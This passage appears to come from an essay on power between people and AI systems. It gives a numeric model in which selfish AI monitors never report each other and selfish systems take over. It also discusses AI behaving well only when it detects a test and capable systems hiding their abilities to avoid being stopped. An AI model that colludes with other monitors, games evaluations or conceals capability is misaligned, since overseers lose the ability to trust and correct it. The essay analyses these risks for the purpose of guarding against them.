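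AI systems might not all be on the same side, though, and Bales suggests that people could ally with some against others. Using AI systems to watch each other is risky if too many of the watchers share the same fault. In Mohseni's model, systems that keep more resources spread faster, so selfish systems, which leave nothing for people, have an advantage unless monitors catch and penalise them. Suppose well-behaved systems leave people a quarter of the resources. If monitors always did their job, they would catch 80 per cent of the selfish systems and take half of what each one had. That average penalty of 40 per cent would make the selfish systems die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, and selfish ones never report each other, the average penalty falls below a quarter once more than 37.5 per cent of the systems are selfish, and the selfish systems then take over.

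Institutions have protected many weak people from strong ones. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes extending checks and balances to AI, so that no single kind of actor in society, AI systems included, can dominate the others. But *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that licences, liability and penalties all depend on someone being able to enforce them. Citizens and soldiers can enforce a constitution against a president, but they might not notice a violation by a very capable AI system, or might have no means of resisting it. If they rely on another AI system to enforce the rules, they must be able to trust it.

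People build AI systems, which gives them an advantage that hardly any weaker party has had before. The Melians, for example, had no say in how Athens trained its generals. Developers can test an AI system thousands of times, examine how it works and refuse to release it. People can also find weaknesses in systems that seem unbeatable. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described how an average human player could beat Go programs rated far above the best human by playing in an unusual style. Researchers had discovered the weakness by training another program to look for one. This is encouraging, but finding a weakness in one game doesn't guarantee that people will find the ones they need elsewhere in time.

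Building something also doesn't ensure control of it. The sultans of Egypt trained the mamluks who overthrew them. AI developers could face a similar problem if a system behaves well only when it detects a test. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports that Hinton calls this the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker that cheated on diesel emissions tests. Mohseni adds that a rule of stopping any system that proves too capable gives every very capable system, even one that means people no harm, a reason to hide its ability.

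Stopping AI development can leave both people and AI systems worse off. Suppose the next generation of AI could benefit people and the existing systems, but would also leave people with less leverage. People might refuse to build it, because nothing would hold the stronger system to the terms its weaker predecessor had agreed to. Strong states have the same difficulty in promising not to make a second demand. Mohseni therefore recommends working out how to bind AI systems to future terms while people can still refuse to go on, since any later arrangement will reflect the bargaining power people have left.
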